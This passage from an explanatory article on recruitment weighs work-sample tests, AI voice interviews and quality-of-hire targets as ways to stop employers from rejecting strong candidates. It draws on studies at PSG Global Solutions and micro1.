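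Like the other experiments on gaps, this one couldn't show whether employers chose better workers. The format also makes years of experience more prominent, which may be why it did better than a resume with no gap. But years of experience barely predict job performance. The new format is fairer to people like Doyle, but it probably doesn't help recruiters much in telling strong applicants from weak ones.

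### Testing applicants on the work

In a work sample, applicants demonstrate a skill instead of describing it. The hospital could give every applicant ten supplier bills and ten delivery notes and ask which ones don't match. Doyle has done this for six years, and her result wouldn't depend on what she calls it.

Based on the validities in Sackett and colleagues' review, screening by work sample would find nearly twice as many strong candidates as screening by years of experience. If software marks the answers, the employer's main expense is designing the exercise. Applicants have to spend time on it, though. If 300 people apply for one job, a 20-minute exercise takes them 100 hours in total, and 299 of them won't be hired.

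Tests can also catch false claims about skills. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) examines an AI interview with a short coding task on the recruitment platform micro1. About 21% of the people who completed it for a junior programming job had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent programmer reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments on whether the person had shown any proficiency. When an employer relies on resumes, people who overstate their skills can take interview places from strong candidates who don't.

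Unsupervised applicants can ask a chatbot to do the exercise. Micro1 calculates a score for suspected cheating, but that score is itself a proxy and can lead to honest applicants being rejected. Supervised tests avoid some of these problems but cost more and require applicants to travel.

### AI interviews for everyone

Software that holds a spoken conversation can give every applicant a structured interview, which few employers could afford with human interviewers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested it at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, found 67,056 eligible, and assigned them at random:

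- 40,103 to an AI interviewer
- 13,557 to a human interviewer
- 13,396 to a choice between the two

Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Of every 10,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
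|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 |

The company had steady vacancies and made an offer to anyone it judged good enough, so few candidates were rejected for lack of places. If a strong candidate is one who would take the job and stay a month, human interviewing missed at least 80 of the 542 strong candidates whom AI interviewing found, or 15%.

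The improvement came from getting more people into the job rather than from keeping them longer. Of those who started, 82% in both groups were still there a month later, though a month is a short time. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. A review of the field, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), describes this result as narrower than the others.

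The AI interviewer may do better because it is more consistent. It covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human interviewers, who more often ended interviews early after deciding that someone was unsuitable. However, 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and the system failed in another 7%. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by AI but relied less on those scores in their decisions.

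The experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, and not interviews with resume screening. PSG already interviewed nearly everyone eligible, so the results don't show how many strong candidates an employer would gain by interviewing people it now rejects on paper. They do suggest that replacing the interviewer needn't make hiring worse, at least for this kind of job. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best. (After the study ended, he took an unpaid advisory position at PSG.)

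AI interviews don't always save money. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest price, the AI would pay for itself after about 8,500 interviews, and at the highest it never would. If it replaced high-wage recruiters, it would break even after 2,000 to 3,000 interviews. Hiring also took slightly longer, a median of 22 days instead of 19, because recruiters took longer to decide on interviews they hadn't conducted. A hospital recruiter who spent six minutes reviewing each of 300 AI interviews would need 30 hours, as long as it would take her to read all 300 resumes.

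#### AI interviews compared with resume screening

In the first experiment by Aka and colleagues, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs had all completed an AI interview. Recruiters saw either the resume with a keyword-based score or the same material plus a report on the interview, a comparison the larger experiment didn't make. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them.

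When recruiters had the AI report, 46% of finalists passed, compared with 29% when they didn't. There were only 140 finalists, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Recruiters with the report chose people with lower resume scores and better demonstrated skills, as one would expect if relying on resume scores had caused them to miss strong candidates. In older data from the platform, the interview improved predictions much more for junior candidates than for experienced ones, whose resumes were already informative.

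The second experiment used a live vacancy with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters chose 35 finalists using AI interviews and 35 using resumes. About 19 of the AI-interview finalists and 12 of the resume finalists passed the final interview, a difference that could be due to chance. Recruiters also had almost three times as many people to choose from in the AI-interview group. Two of the study's authors work at micro1.

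Three-quarters of the people invited to the 35-minute AI interview didn't complete it. Recruiters could still have chosen them but in practice didn't, so not finishing worked like a knockout filter. People who finished had only slightly better resume scores than those who didn't, and after accounting for other traits, the two groups had about the same predicted chance of passing. If strong candidates were equally common in both groups, the interview requirement removed three-quarters of them before anyone had assessed their skills.

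The new filter may partly measure motivation. Five months later, 21% of the people who completed the interview and failed it had listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. But someone with a job, small children or several other applications to finish may have good reasons not to spend 35 minutes on one employer. About 6,400 people spent some 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, on interviews for a single advertised position, and almost none of them were hired.

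Other kinds of automated interview also put people off. *A Brave New World of Hiring* randomly assigned applicants for technology jobs to different interview requirements. About 85% continued when there was no interview. Having to record answers without an interviewer cut that by 45 percentage points, while a live online interview with a person cut it by 17. Recorded interviews also deterred the best-qualified applicants, and women were five points less likely than men to complete them. In a follow-up survey experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and assumed that more competitors had been invited. These recordings were one-way, so the losses may be smaller when the software responds to applicants. At PSG, 78% of applicants offered a choice picked the AI interviewer, although those who did had lower test scores on average.

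Employers are adopting these tools anyway. The Next Web's *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls* reports that about a third of one customer's new hires had begun the hiring process with a voice agent. That figure doesn't show how many strong applicants hung up. Having a person review AI rejections might recover some strong candidates, but the two studies described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* found only that it improved applicants' opinion of the employer.

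### Judging recruiters by how their hires turn out

An employer could also judge its recruiters on whether new employees do well and stay, rather than on how quickly they fill jobs. Few organizations measure quality of hire, and evidence that measuring it reduces false negatives is hard to find.

A single recruiter makes too few hires in a year to be judged reliably on how many of them stay. Perry's average recruiter makes about 29. Suppose 90% of one recruiter's hires stay for a year and 80% of another's do. With 29 hires each, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be luck. Bringing the margin down to 10 points would take about 96 hires from each recruiter, or more than three years of work. Managers would also have to account for some jobs being harder to stay in than others. Measuring the whole department is more practical, but it gives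 each recruiter less reason to change.

The new target is also a proxy, and it leaves out everyone who wasn't hired. The recruiter's retention figure falls if she advances Doyle and Doyle leaves after two months, but it doesn't change if she rejects Doyle, however well Doyle would have done. A recruiter judged this way may become more careful and rely even more on degrees and unbroken work histories, because those look safe.

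The hospital could balance the target by including some of the people it rejects. If it interviewed 60 randomly chosen rejected applicants every quarter, at a cost of about $3,000, it would have 240 results in a year. If 5% of them were strong, it could estimate that share to within about three percentage points. It could also hire the best of them and compare their work with other recruits' work. To include people like Doyle, it would have to draw the sample before applying the degree question.
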